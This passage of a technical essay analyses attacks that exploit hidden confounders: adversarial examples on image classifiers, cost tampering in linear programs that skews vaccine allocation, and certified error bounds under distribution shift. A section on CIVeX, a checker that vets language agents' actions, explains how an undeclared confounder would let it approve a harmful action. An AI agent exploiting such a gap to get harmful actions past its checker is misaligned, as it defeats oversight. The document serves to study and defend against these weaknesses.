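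Attacks can exceed that limit without using a causal model. APGD-ℓ1, which limits the total change to a picture instead of the change to each pixel, fooled the adversarially trained model on 57.2% of the Pendulum pictures. SAE, which only alters colours, did about as well as CADE on Pendulum. CADE clearly beat every other attack on CelebA, so knowing the causes may have helped with faces.

It is harder to be sure that edited faces keep their correct labels. Cai and colleagues discuss an edited face that looks more feminine but keeps its receding hairline, and suggest that the classifier failed because its training data lacked bald women. But a hairline also affects how old somebody looks, so the correct label may be unclear for some of the 47%. They do not report asking people to label the edited pictures.

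### How much is due to the generated pictures?

According to CADE's theory, changing the light's angle in Pendulum should do little harm, because the light is a co-parent and the shadows change with it. Yet changing only the light fooled the adversarially trained ResNet-50 on 72.8% of pictures. Cai and colleagues attribute this partly to the generative model's slightly imperfect pictures, which the classifier tended to get wrong because it had learned from perfect drawings.

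As a check, the same kinds of changes were made in the original drawing program, which produces perfect pictures. The success rate for the light's angle fell to almost zero, while changes to the shadow still fooled the classifier. This supports the theory and also means the generator inflated the main results.

Cai and colleagues also attribute the difference to CADE's ability to follow the classifier's gradients, whereas the drawing-program test changed the variables at random. But this can't explain most of the difference, because a version of CADE that changed the light's angle at random still fooled the adversarially trained ResNet-50 on 59.0% of pictures, so the flawed pictures are the more likely cause.

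Pendulum divides a range of 45 degrees into 50 labels of about 0.9 degrees each, so a generated picture that misplaces the pendulum by a single degree can count as a successful attack. Cai and colleagues could have checked for this by running each picture through the generator without changing any variable and counting the errors, but they do not report doing so. Random changes to the shadow's length succeeded on 83.2% of pictures, well above the 59.0% for the light, so the shadow does seem to matter, but the 98.6% is not a good estimate of how much.

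CADE's pictures are also not genuine inputs, because real shadows follow from the light and an attacker choosing among real scenes could not find a photograph with a mismatched shadow. CADE shows that an adversarially trained model can depend heavily on an effect of the label, but not whether the same model would fail on real pictures after a hidden cause became more common. That depends on which correlations the model has learned to use.

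### When does adversarial training increase reliance on spurious features?

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) showed in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* that adversarial training can encourage a model to use unreliable correlations. They call a feature core if the label depends on it, and spurious if it is only correlated with the label.

Their theorem concerns linear regression with normally distributed inputs. The label is Y = θ_optᵀX + W, where W is independent noise and θ_opt gives no weight to the spurious features. A model predicts Y as θᵀX, and the attacker adds a change δ with ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε to maximize the squared error.

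Let r = Y − θᵀX be the model's error on the clean input. The attacker can move the prediction by at most ε‖θ‖_q, where ‖·‖_q is the dual norm, defined by 1/p + 1/q = 1. Since the attacker always pushes in the direction that makes the error larger, the worst squared error is

(|r| + ε‖θ‖_q)²

The clean error r is normal with mean zero and some standard deviation σ_θ, so |r| is √(2/π)·σ_θ on average. Expanding the square gives the loss that adversarial training minimises:

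L(θ) = σ_θ² + 2√(2/π)·ε·σ_θ·‖θ‖_q + ε²‖θ‖_q²

Ordinary training minimises only the first term, which is smallest at θ_opt, where the spurious features have no weight. The other two terms penalise large weights. If a spurious feature lets the model make nearly the same predictions with smaller weights, adversarial training will give it weight.

For example, suppose Y equals a single core feature, and a spurious feature is an almost exact copy of it in the training data. A model can put all its weight on the core feature, with weights (1, 0), or split it evenly, with weights (½, ½). Either way it makes almost no errors on clean inputs, so only the last term of the loss matters:

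| Limit on the attacker | Weights (1, 0) | Weights (½, ½) |
|---|---|---|
| Total change (ℓ1) | ε² | ε²/4 |
| Euclidean length (ℓ2) | ε² | ε²/2 |
| Largest single change (ℓ∞) | ε² | ε² |

Splitting the weight helps under the ℓ1 and ℓ2 limits because the attacker can no longer concentrate the whole perturbation on one important feature. Under the ℓ∞ limit, splitting doesn't help because the attacker can change every feature by ε at once. But relying on the spurious feature does help if it has a larger scale. If its values are three times those of the core feature, a weight of ⅓ on the spurious feature alone predicts Y just as well, and the loss falls to ε²/9.

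This choice becomes harmful when the correlation changes. Suppose a hidden cause made the two features move together, and after this cause shifts, the spurious feature becomes the negative of the core feature. The model with weights (1, 0) still predicts perfectly, but the model with weights (½, ½) now predicts zero for every case.

Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern numerically, using two core and three spurious features. Under ℓ1 and ℓ2 limits, the share of weight on the spurious features increased with ε. Under ℓ∞, it increased only when the spurious features had a larger scale. When they then used random noise to break the correlations, models that used all the features degraded more than models restricted to the core ones.

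The theorem covers a milder threat than the marker example. In this regression, the distribution of Y given all the inputs never changes, so breaking the correlation is a covariate shift, and a model that uses only core features is safe from it. The hospital has no core feature, because the meaning of its only reading depends on exposure.

### Backgrounds in photographs

Moayeri and colleagues tested the idea on real classifiers by comparing twenty adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. The adversarially trained models were ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet under ℓ2 or ℓ∞ limits, with five values of ε for each. In photographs, the background is often a spurious feature because certain objects tend to appear in certain places.

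The test closest to a confounder shift used Waterbirds, a collection in which researchers pasted pictures of birds onto backgrounds. Water birds appear over water and land birds over land in 95% of the training pictures, but in only 50% of the test pictures. Moayeri and colleagues retrained only the last layer of each network on Waterbirds, which kept the adversarially trained features in place. All ten ℓ2 models and six of the ten ℓ∞ models had a larger gap in accuracy between matching and mismatched backgrounds than the ordinary model of the same size.

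As in the marker example, an attacker who can change the mix of cases does more damage with the same shift when this gap between the stratum errors is larger. The researchers could measure the gap because they knew every background, whereas the hospital has no record of exposure.

ImageNet-9, which sorts ImageNet objects into nine broad classes, gave a similar but weaker result. One version of the dataset replaces each picture's background with one from another picture of the same class, and another uses a background from a random class. The drop in accuracy from the first version to the second measures how much a model relies on backgrounds that fit the object. Nine of the ten ℓ2 models had a larger drop than the ordinary models, but only five of the ten ℓ∞ models did. The relative drop was 18.9% for a ResNet-50 trained with an ℓ2 limit of 5 and 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet-50.

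Both collections consist of edited pictures. ObjectNet is better evidence about genuine inputs because it consists of photographs people took of household objects in their own homes. Adversarially trained models are less accurate than ordinary ones to begin with, so Moayeri and colleagues divided each model's accuracy on ObjectNet by its accuracy on ImageNet. This ratio was lower for the adversarially trained models. When they used ImageNet-C instead of ObjectNet, the ratio was roughly the same for all models. ImageNet-C adds blur, noise and other distortions but keeps the usual backgrounds.

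The contrast suggests that unusual settings hurt adversarially trained models more than poor image quality does. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the background, because the objects in ObjectNet also appear at unusual angles and rotations. Moayeri and colleagues tested the effect of the background more directly by adding noise either to the object or to its surroundings and comparing the loss of accuracy. As the ℓ2 limit grew, models became less sensitive to the object relative to the surroundings. For ℓ∞ models, this held on RIVAL10, a set with ten classes, but not on a set covering all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They suspect that the theorem's condition on scale explains the difference, because with 1,000 classes a small change to a background may be enough to make it suggest another class.

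The evidence is fairly strong for ℓ2 training and mixed for ℓ∞ training. It comes from two fairly small networks and does not settle how heavily larger models trained on more varied data would depend on backgrounds. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* reports a related problem in inverse adversarial training, a variant that uses a model's most confident predictions to stabilise learning. High confidence often came from overfitting to the background instead of recognising the object. The paper also warns against simply suppressing backgrounds, because they sometimes contain useful information.

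### Does confounding cause adversarial examples?

Other researchers attribute ordinary adversarial examples to confounding and have built defences on that idea. In *Adversarial Visual Robustness by Causal Intervention*, Tang, Tao and Zhang (2021) argue that these examples work because models rely on patterns that merely occur together with a label. A classifier for handwritten digits might identify a 1 by counting vertical edges instead of recognising its shape, and an attacker can add a few faint edges much more easily than redraw the digit.

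This seems to conflict with the finding that adversarial training increases reliance on spurious features. Moayeri and colleagues noted this and ran an experiment to investigate. They tinted most CIFAR-10 pictures from five classes slightly red and most from the other five slightly green, then trained ordinary networks on them. The stronger the correlation between tint and class, the more accurate the network was under attack, as long as the test pictures had the same correlation.

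The two results are compatible if they concern different patterns. Small changes to pixels can erase a faint edge or a local texture, but they can't turn a lake into a forest. Adversarial training penalizes reliance on patterns that such changes can erase, but not on patterns that survive them. An attacker who shifts a hidden cause can exploit both kinds, because the shift brings in new scenes instead of altering existing ones.

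Tang and colleagues limit their defence, CiiV, to fragile patterns. Their example of a sturdier pattern is a keyboard, which often appears next to a computer monitor and can become a confounder for it. They leave such cases out because the rules for adversarial examples do not let an attacker add or remove a keyboard. But someone who chooses which images a model receives could send photographs of monitors without keyboards.

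CiiV uses an instrumental variable, a standard tool for estimating a causal effect when a confounder is unrecorded. An instrument R influences X, is independent of the confounder C, and affects Y only through X. In a linear model,

x = w₁c + w₂r + b

y = w₃x + w₄c

where b is the part of x that depends on neither c nor r. Changing r while c and b stay the same changes x and y together, and the ratio of the two changes is w₃, the effect of X on Y. The confounder cancels out without anyone having to measure it.

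Tang and colleagues used masks as the instrument. The masks keep more pixels near one point of the picture and fewer toward the edges, as the human retina does. They are drawn without reference to the picture's content, so they are independent of any confounder in it. Training then encourages the network's features to grow in proportion to how much of the picture the mask shows. Tang and colleagues assume that an object's real shape behaves this way under different masks and that fragile patterns do not.

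Under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, with an ℓ∞ limit of 8 brightness steps, CiiV alone was 43.2% accurate on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training with PGD had the same accuracy, and combining the two raised it to 54.2%. On mini-ImageNet, a smaller set of ImageNet pictures, CiiV alone was 8.7% accurate under the same attack, compared with 13.5% for adversarial training.

These figures may overstate CiiV's robustness because it adds randomness to its inputs. Randomised defences have often appeared stronger than they were, since an attack that ignores the randomness can follow misleading gradients. An attacker can solve this problem by averaging over many random draws, but Tang and colleagues do not describe such an attack. They did run several attacks that need no gradients, and all were weaker.

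CiiV averages each picture over several random changes in exposure. In Tang and colleagues' own tests, its accuracy under the ℓ∞ version of AutoAttack was 37.9% with five changes and 57.3% with one. They explain that less averaging suppresses more of the confounding patterns. But less averaging also makes the defence noisier, so the higher accuracy may only mean that it is harder to attack by standard methods. No independent attack on CiiV seems to have appeared since, so its robustness remains unconfirmed.

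*Demystifying Causal Features on Adversarial Examples and Causal Inoculation for Robust Network* (Kim, Lee and Ro, 2023) uses a different instrument, the difference between a network's internal features for a clean picture and those for its attacked copy. One small network is trained to recover features that predict the correct label, while a second network is trained to find the cases that make this hardest. The resulting method, CAFE, adds a term to adversarial training that pulls the features of attacked pictures toward the recovered ones.

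In the CAFE paper's tests, the method improved five existing defences on three datasets. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack rose by 0.6 to 3.9 percentage points. A ResNet-18 with standard adversarial training improved from 43.0% to 46.2%, but most of the stronger defences gained only about one point.

The gains probably do not come from removing a confounder, because the instrument does not seem to meet the requirements. An attack computes its changes from the picture and its label, so the difference in features is unlikely to be independent of whatever influences both. Kim and colleagues also argue that the difference has no direct relation to the label, because a network that receives only this difference gets 0.0% of labels right. But random guessing among ten classes would get about 10% right, so a score of zero means that the difference carries information about the label, namely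 which answer the attack was pushing the network away from.

The evaluations of both defences cover only tampering. Tang and colleagues also tried Gaussian noise, other gradient-free attacks and limits of up to 96 brightness steps, but these all alter the pictures. *Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of Causality*, which introduced the CausalAdv defence, reports tests against standard tampering attacks such as AutoAttack. These results give no evidence of how either defence performs against an attacker who sends genuine inputs from a shifted population.

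In the marker example, even a perfect instrumental variable would not give the hospital a useful model. The marker reading is an effect of the disease, so changing the reading would not change anyone's health. An estimate using the instrumental variable would correctly find that the causal effect of X on Y is zero, and a model based only on that effect would give every patient the same answer.

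## Is every unmeasured confounder exploitable?

Zečević and colleagues, who coined the phrase "hidden confounder attack", first argued in the preprint *Intriguing Parameters of Structural Causal Models* (2021) that a large class of optimisation problems is open to attack whenever the data behind them omit a common cause. If they were right, a planner would have to record every confounder to be safe. But the attack slightly alters the numbers in the problem, and its success depends on how close the problem already is to a tie. The proof would work equally well for an unrecorded variable that confounds nothing.

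### From data to a linear program

A linear program chooses the best values for a list of variables x when the goal and the limits are all linear:

maximise w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_n x_n, subject to Ax ≤ b and x ≥ 0

The matrix A and the vector b express limits, such as the number of vaccine doses available. The numbers in w are usually called costs, even in problems like this one, where higher is better. Planners use linear programs to match workers to jobs, find cheap routes and run energy systems.

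Zečević and colleagues wanted an equivalent of the adversarial example for such programs. They concluded that finding a tiny change to w that makes the solver return a very different solution means little by itself. A classifier that labels a dog as a washing machine is obviously wrong, but people judge the solution of a linear program only by its total, so if two solutions have nearly the same total, nobody has a reason to mind which one the solver picks.

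They found a reason for concern in how the costs are produced. A planner collects data D, generated by some structural causal model, and computes the costs from them with a rule φ, so that w = φ(D). The rule can use only the information in D.

In the main example, a planner has too few vaccine doses for everyone. The simulated data include each person's health and priority, and the planner's rule favours people with poor health and high priority. Wealth influences both variables but is not in the data. The attacker changes the costs slightly, and the solver returns a different allocation with almost the same total. People in greater need still get their doses, but the new allocation disproportionately favours the wealthy, which the planner cannot see without data on wealth.

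The attack finds the right change with a solver that averages its solutions over several noisy copies of the costs. The averaged solution changes gradually as the costs change, so the attacker can follow its gradient, much as attackers do with neural networks.

Two further examples fit the idea less well. In one, a self-driving car travels from New York to San Francisco through Canada because a small change in the tolls makes that route as cheap as the direct one. The car emits far more CO₂ this way, but the emissions are a consequence of the route, not a common cause of anything in the data. The other example is a plan for a household's energy supply over a year. Cutting the assumed price of solar panels by 80% raises the planned solar capacity from 1.76 to 7.15, and Zečević and colleagues suggest that the extra panels bring a hidden risk of fire or of injury to installers. But an 80% cut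 is not a small change, and the two solutions are not equally good, since the total cost falls from 597 to 468.

### The theorem and its proof

The theorem covers programs that a planner builds unit by unit, which means that each person or road in the data has its own entries in w, from which one could recover that unit's data. For these programs, Zečević and colleagues state that

the causal model omits a confounder ⟺ the program is prone to a hidden confounder attack

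Under the paper's definition, a program is prone to the attack if there are a score h and an altered cost vector ŵ that meet three conditions. First, h depends on a solution only through the confounder values of the chosen units, as the total wealth of everyone who gets a dose does. Second, h gives different solutions different values. Third, the solver's solution under ŵ has a different score from its original solution.

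The proof relies on two assumptions about the program:

- **A nearby tie.** Some cost vector within distance ε of w has more than one optimal solution.
- **A changed solution.** The solver returns a different solution for the altered costs ŵ than for w.

Suppose the model omits a confounder C. Zečević and colleagues use a fuller model that includes C to define h. There are several solutions to choose from because of the nearby tie, and they also assume that the solver switches from one to another. Since h gives different solutions different values, the switch changes the score, which completes the attack. Conversely, there can be no hidden confounder attack without a hidden confounder, because they define these attacks as ones that exploit a hidden confounder.

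This proof does not use the fact that C is a common cause, so it would also work if C were any other unrecorded variable, such as the number of letters in each person's surname. If the planner had recorded wealth but left it out of the costs, the same small change would produce the same skewed allocation, though it would no longer be called a hidden confounder attack.

The proof also has a gap, because a suitable h does not always exist. Suppose C is whether a person was exposed to a solvent, and the new allocation replaces one exposed person with another. The confounder values of the chosen people are then unchanged, so any score based only on those values is the same for both allocations. The same problem arises when C is wealth and the only change is that two people swap appointments.

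### What does the confounder contribute?

When a program has one dose for two people, the gap between their need scores determines whether an attacker can redirect the dose, while the confounder, wealth, affects how much harm that does. Suppose the first person is poor and has a score of 0.700, and the second is rich and has a score of 0.695. Adding 0.01 to the second score gives the dose to the rich person. If the scores were 0.9 and 0.5, the same change would have no effect, however large the difference in wealth.

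In optimisation, the stability radius is the largest change that cannot alter the solution. *Managing Solution Stability in Decision-Focused Learning with Cost Regularization* (2026) works through a two-variable program like this one, where the radius is the absolute difference between the two costs. *Smoothed analysis of stability radii for the assignment problem* (2026) proves that, for assignment problems of any size, the radius equals the distance to the nearest tie and any smaller change leaves the same unique optimum. *Accessible Complexity Bounds for Restarted PDHG on Linear Programs* (2024) uses the corresponding distance for general linear programs with a unique solution.

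The nearby-tie assumption therefore fails whenever ε is smaller than this distance. If the attacker can make ε arbitrarily large, the assumption is almost trivial, since setting every cost to zero makes all feasible solutions tie. Zečević and colleagues first call both assumptions fairly weak, but later concede that this one is more demanding than its counterpart for classifiers.

Near-ties are easier to find in large programs. Suppose a rival allocation replaces k of the recipients with k other people. Changing every score by at most r can then shift the difference between the two totals by up to 2kr, so the attacker needs

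r ≥ (difference between the totals) / 2k

If the rival allocation replaces 50 people and its total is 1 point lower, changing each score by 0.01 is enough to produce a tie. A citywide vaccine programme probably has many such rivals, so the attack could be a realistic concern there, even though the theorem does not prove that it is.

Confounding may even make a variable less useful to this attacker. The attacker can only swap people whose need scores are nearly equal, so the damage depends on how much wealth varies among people with similar scores. If wealth and need follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.8, only 36% of the variance in wealth remains among people with the same score, compared with all of it if the two were unrelated. Confounding does skew the allocation before any attack, because a rule based on health and priority also selects indirectly on wealth.

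### Tampering with costs

The attacker in these examples changes the costs but not the distribution of wealth. If the costs come directly from people's records, at least some of the altered costs are false, so the program does not receive genuine inputs. This is tampering in the sense of the earlier sections, applied to a linear program instead of a classifier. Other attacks on data involve no false values. Koyuncu, Gittens and colleagues, for instance, study attackers who choose which entries of a dataset go missing but do not insert or alter any.

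The attack is a form of tampering, so the usual kind of guarantee covers it. For a linear program, a stability radius provides such a guarantee, and a planner can calculate it without knowing anything about wealth. If the attacker cannot change the costs by as much as the radius, the allocation will not change.

An attacker using only genuine inputs would have to change who applies to the vaccine programme, for example by recruiting wealthy applicants whose true need is slightly greater than that of the current recipients. The solver would then give them doses because the planner's policy favours them. Zečević and colleagues do not study this attack.

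### Is a defence possible?

Zečević and colleagues call the question of how to defend against their attack "ill-posed". They equate being open to attack with omitting a confounder, and every realistic model omits something, so they conclude that planners will always be exploitable in some way.

This seems too pessimistic. Once the planner has thought of wealth and recorded it, they can add a limit to the program:

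wealth₁·x₁ + wealth₂·x₂ + … + wealth_n·x_n ≤ B

where B is the highest total wealth of recipients that the planner will accept. This limit is linear, so the problem is still a linear program. It also does not contain w, so every allocation the solver returns will satisfy it, whatever the attacker does to the costs. The planner does pay a price. The limit may rule out the allocation that best meets medical need, and it can produce solutions that give somebody half a dose, which an ordinary assignment problem avoids. The protection also fails if the attacker can falsify the wealth records.

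A gentler option is to use wealth only as a tie-breaker. It would have to apply to near-ties too, because an attacker could otherwise avoid it by making one allocation slightly better than the other.

Before choosing either, the planner could calculate the highest and lowest total wealth over all allocations close to the best one. The difference would bound what an attacker could achieve by switching between these allocations. *A Robust Approach to Quantifying Uncertainty in Matching Problems of Causal Inference* makes the same kind of calculation for a problem with no attacker. When researchers pair treated with untreated subjects to estimate an effect, many pairings are equally acceptable and can give different results, so the paper computes the highest and lowest results over all of them.

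Zečević and colleagues could reply that the attacker will switch to another attribute, such as whether people live in a city, which a limit on wealth would not prevent. But the planner can look for near-ties without listing any attributes. *Preventing Model Extraction in Contextual Linear Optimization* (2026) describes a method that does this for another purpose, to stop outsiders from copying a model by studying its decisions. The method checks whether the predicted costs lie within a small angle of the region where a neighbouring solution would be optimal. If they do, it chooses at random among the best solution and the eligible neighbours. In the vaccine example, a lottery among people with nearly equal scores would make it much harder to steer doses toward the wealthy, although an attacker could still try to push people into or out of the lottery.

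### Confounders that give an attacker little

The attacks from the first section, which change how common U is, don't work for every hidden confounder either. Suppose that exposure to the solvent strengthened the marker instead of reversing it, so that readings averaged 4Y in exposed patients and still averaged 3Y in the others. Exposure would still be an unrecorded common cause of the reading and the disease. But the error would be 0.135% for unexposed patients and 0.003% for exposed patients, so raising exposure from 5% to 80% would reduce the overall error from 0.128% to 0.030%. An attacker could do the most damage by eliminating exposure, which would increase the overall error to 0.135%.

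The strength of the confounder also matters, and *CIVeX* (Rovai, 2026) measured this in a different setting. CIVeX is a program that checks the actions of language agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools) before they take effect. For example, an agent might notice in old logs that databases with an extra index respond faster and propose adding one. But the logs could be misleading if engineers mostly added indexes to databases that were already fast for some other reason.

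CIVeX's operator supplies a causal graph showing which variables influence the action T and the outcome Y, and whether a hidden confounder links them. If the recorded variables are enough to isolate the effect of T on Y, CIVeX estimates this effect, θ, and a lower confidence bound on it. It approves the action if the bound is at least zero and the action's cost is acceptable, and rejects it otherwise. If a hidden confounder makes the effect impossible to estimate from the logs, CIVeX requests an experiment when the action is cheap and reversible, and abstains otherwise.

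In Rovai's database example, query volume and write volume are the only common causes, and both are in the logs. The estimated saving is 3.10 milliseconds with a lower bound of 2.85, so CIVeX approves the index.

Rovai proved that the probability of approving a harmful action is at most α, usually 5%, if the graph is correct and the statistical assumptions hold. An action is harmful if its true effect θ is below zero, and CIVeX approves an action only if the lower bound on θ is zero or more. CIVeX can therefore approve a harmful action only when the bound is above θ, which happens with probability at most α. This limits harmful approvals as a share of all proposals, not of approvals. If CIVeX approved only 10% of proposals, half of those approvals could be harmful without exceeding the 5% limit.

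### A sweep over confounder strength

To test CIVeX, Rovai simulated 1,890 proposed actions of six kinds, such as restarting a service or changing a cache. In 840 of them, a hidden confounder U influenced both the action and the outcome strongly enough to make many harmful actions look beneficial in the logs, and many beneficial ones look harmful. The logged difference in outcomes between cases with and without the action is

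θ + β · (average U with the action − average U without it)

where β is the effect of U on the outcome. A second coefficient, γ, describes how strongly U influences the choice of action. Rovai gave both the same size and varied it from 0.5 to 4.0. The table compares CIVeX with PolicyGate, a simpler check that relies on the association in the logs. The score rewards good decisions and penalises bad ones in proportion to the size of the effect, and a perfect checker would get 2.75.

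| Strength of U | Harmful approvals, PolicyGate | Score, PolicyGate | Harmful approvals, CIVeX | Score, CIVeX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0% | 2.75 | 0.0% | 2.24 |
| 1.5 | 0.2% | 2.65 | 0.0% | 2.24 |
| 2.0 | 5.1% | 1.92 | 0.0% | 2.24 |
| 2.5 | 30.5% | −0.42 | 0.0% | 2.24 |
| 3.0 | 44.1% | −1.68 | 0.0% | 2.24 |
| 4.0 | 45.6% | −1.80 | 0.0% | 2.24 |

Up to a strength of 1.0, the hidden confounder did no damage, and PolicyGate did better than CIVeX because it was less cautious. If U is normally distributed, the misleading part of the logged difference is about 0.8 at strength 1, 2.4 at strength 2 and 4.1 at strength 3. The average true effect in the simulation is about 2.8, so the confounder starts to reverse most of the signs between strengths 2 and 3, which is about where the failures begin.

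Rovai, rather than an attacker, set the signs of the coefficients in this test so that U would mislead, and calls the result "a definitional adversary, not an empirical one". The sweep therefore measures how strong a confounder must be to cause harm when everything else is arranged against the checker. It doesn't show how often real confounders are that strong, or whether an attacker could find and use them.

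CIVeX's constant results also follow largely from the design. The graph it was given always included a hidden confounder, so it requested an experiment instead of relying on the logs. The simulation then supplied data in which the action was randomized, and therefore independent of U, at every confounding strength. When Rovai removed the option to experiment, CIVeX scored 0.99 on the 840 strongly confounded actions, the same as a checker that refuses every action.

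Rovai also tested CIVeX with worse graphs by treating some recorded confounders as hidden. CIVeX still approved no harmful actions, but the share of all proposals that it correctly approved fell from 32.4% to 17.9%. These graphs also marked where a confounder was missing. Rovai did not test the more dangerous error, a graph that omits a confounder without marking it. With such a graph, at strength 2.5, an action with a true effect of −2 would appear to have an effect of about +1.3. With enough data, the lower bound would be above zero and CIVeX would approve the action.

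## What can be guaranteed when only the size of the shift is bounded?

A hospital that has never recorded exposure to the solvent can still bound its model's error after an attack if it knows how much the attacker could change the share of exposed patients. Several formulas compute such a guarantee from that limit and the model's measured error on ordinary test data. In the marker example, these bounds come within about two percentage points of the real error of 79.9%. The limit is hard to justify, because the hospital cannot get it from data that leave out exposure.

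### Ambiguity sets

The bounds come from distributionally robust optimisation, which judges a model by its average loss under the worst distribution in a chosen set:

minimise over θ: max_{Q ∈ A} E_(x,y)~Q [ L(θ, x, y) ]

The ambiguity set A contains the distributions over which the guarantee is supposed to hold, usually every distribution within some distance of the training distribution P. Unlike in adversarial training, the attacker picks one distribution for the whole population, as someone who shifts U does. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) attaches a family of distributions to each clean example and takes the worst one for that example, so despite its name, the loss still concerns altered copies of inputs.

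Developers can train a model to reduce this maximum or calculate it for a finished model. The result, which papers often call a certificate, bounds the average error over a population but does not show that predictions stay constant near any particular input.

### From a limit on U to a limit on the data

The attacker changes the distribution of U, but the model's error depends on the distribution of X and Y. A confounder shift leaves P(X, Y given U) fixed, so the same random process generates X and Y from U before and after the attack. By the data-processing inequality, putting two distributions through the same random process cannot move them further apart, so the distribution of X and Y shifts no more than the distribution of U.

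The proof is short. Let p be the probabilities in training and q those after the attack. For a case (x, y), the ratio of new to old probability is

q(x, y) / p(x, y) = Σ_u p(u given x, y) · q(u) / p(u)

This is an average of the ratios for U, weighted by how likely each value of U is for such a case. An average cannot exceed its largest term, so if no value of U becomes more than 16 times as common, no kind of case does either.

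Many other distances have the form of an f-divergence, which averages a convex function f of the ratio, with f(1) = 0:

D_f(Q, P) = Σ p · f(q / p)

Total variation uses f(r) = ½|r − 1|, for example, and the chi-square divergence uses f(r) = (r − 1)². A convex function of an average is never larger than the average of the function, so

Σ_{x,y} p(x, y) · f(q(x, y) / p(x, y)) ≤ Σ_u p(u) · f(q(u) / p(u))

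The left side is the distance between the old and new distributions of cases, and the right side is the distance between the old and new distributions of U. A limit on the right is also a limit on the left. The two sides are equal if U can be determined from X and Y together. This is nearly true in the marker example, because a reading that contradicts the diagnosis almost always comes from an exposed patient. The hospital therefore loses very little by working with U.

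### Bounds on the error

Write e_P for the model's error in training and e_Q for its error after the attack. Three of the bounds are

total variation: e_Q ≤ e_P + TV

chi-square: e_Q ≤ e_P + √(χ² · e_P · (1 − e_P))

likelihood ratio: e_Q ≤ c · e_P

Total variation is the largest change in the probability of any event, and a wrong answer is one such event. The chi-square bound follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. In the last bound, c is the largest factor by which any value of U becomes more common, so errors can become at most c times as common.

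Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, use the Hellinger distance H instead, where H² = 1 − Σ √(p · q). They treat each distribution as a vector of length one whose entries are the square roots of its probabilities, so that the distance between two distributions becomes an angle. Their formula for the classification error simplifies to

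e_Q ≤ sin²(α + β), where sin²α = e_P and cos β = 1 − H²

as long as α + β is at most 90 degrees. The training error sets one angle, the shift sets the other, and in the worst case they add up.

When exposure rises from 5% to 80%, the total variation is 0.75 and c is 0.80 / 0.05 = 16. The chi-square divergence is 0.75²/0.05 + 0.75²/0.95 = 11.84. The angles in the Hellinger bound are 13.1 and 50.5 degrees. The table also gives the bounds for the harmless variant from the previous section, in which exposure strengthens the marker instead of reversing it.

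| Limit on the change in U | Marker example | Harmless variant |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation 0.75 | 80.1% | 75.1% |
| Squared Hellinger distance 0.364 | 80.2% | 63.1% |
| Chi-square 11.84 | 81.0% | 12.5% |
| Likelihood ratio 16 | 81.9% | 2.1% |
| Real error after the attack | 79.9% | 0.03% |

In the marker example, all four bounds are valid and nearly exact. A hospital that considered such a shift possible would learn in advance that the model could be wrong about four patients in five. The bounds also cover every other distribution of U within the same limit, so they hold even if the attacker studies the model before choosing a distribution.

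In the harmless variant the bounds are still valid, but most are too loose to be useful. They allow for the worst case, in which the attack adds precisely the cases that the model gets wrong. That is nearly what happens in the marker example, but not in the variant. The likelihood-ratio bound is the tightest here because it multiplies the training error, which is tiny, while the total variation bound adds 75 percentage points to it. A hospital can compute all four bounds and use the lowest.

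The formulas also give the largest shift that keeps the error within a chosen limit. If the hospital can tolerate an error of 10%, the total variation bound guarantees that limit as long as exposure rises from 5% to no more than about 9.9%.

### Tests on large models

Weber and colleagues derived a bound that works for any model, including large neural networks whose internals nobody can analyse. It requires only a loss that cannot exceed some maximum and a sample of ordinary test cases. Once corrected for sample size, the bound holds with 99% probability. They computed it for image classifiers on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 and for language models on Yelp reviews and SNLI, a set of sentence pairs. They say nobody had previously obtained bounds below 100% for problems as large as ImageNet.

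A test of how close the bounds come to the actual errors used 100,000 random changes in class frequencies on CIFAR-10 and Yelp. The bounds always held, but there was a clear gap between them and the errors. Part of the gap arises because random changes are rarely the worst ones. The ambiguity set also contains many distributions that no change in class frequencies could produce, and the bound has to cover those.

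Another test used handwritten digits. In the training data, the digits 0 to 4 were green and 5 to 9 were red, and the test data swapped the colours. A classifier trained to separate the two groups relied on colour, so it was perfect on the training colours and failed on the swapped ones. Weber and colleagues then mixed the two collections in varying proportions. This resembles a confounder shift, with the colour scheme as U, except that the scheme influences the picture but not the label. The bounds were tight. If a share γ of the pictures has the old colours, then cos β = √γ, and with no errors in training the bound is 1 − γ, which is exactly the error of a classifier that gets every swapped picture wrong.

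### Why measuring the inputs is not enough

Under covariate shift, the hospital could in principle estimate the size of the shift from unlabeled data instead of assuming it. Weber and colleagues point out that the Hellinger distance between the full distributions then equals the distance between the input distributions, though they add that this is difficult to estimate in practice.

Under a confounder shift, this shortcut would be dangerous. The share of negative readings rises from 52% to 82%, a squared Hellinger distance of about 0.05, compared with 0.364 for exposure. With 0.05, the formula gives a bound of about 28%, but the real error is 79.9%. Measuring the disease rate instead doesn't help, because it also rises from 52% to 82% and gives the same bound. The data-processing inequality prevents the shift in the readings from exceeding the shift in U, but allows it to be much smaller.

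### Can developers train against these bounds?

For classification error, all four bounds depend on the model only through its training error, and they rise with that error until they reach 100%. The model with the lowest bound is therefore the one with the fewest training errors.

In the marker example, this leads to the wrong choice. The model that reports disease for everybody has a training error of 48%, and adding 0.75 for total variation gives a bound above 100%. But its error is 50% among unexposed patients and 10% among exposed ones, so no change in exposure could raise it above 50%. The hospital's rule has a worse outcome despite its better bound. Losses other than the error rate can rank models differently, but the ambiguity set still doesn't account for how a particular model's loss varies with U.

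For linear models, *GRIT* (2025) bounds one part of the extra risk using both the size of the shift and the model's sensitivity to the features that shift, so two models with the same training error can get different bounds. To reduce this sensitivity, a developer must first find out which features are unstable.

### Wasserstein guarantees

Divergences measure how much more or less common each case becomes, but ignore how similar the cases are. The Wasserstein distance measures how far cases have to move. It pairs old cases with new ones in the cheapest possible way and averages the cost c of turning one into the other:

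W(P, Q) = min over pairings of E[ c(Z, Z′) ]

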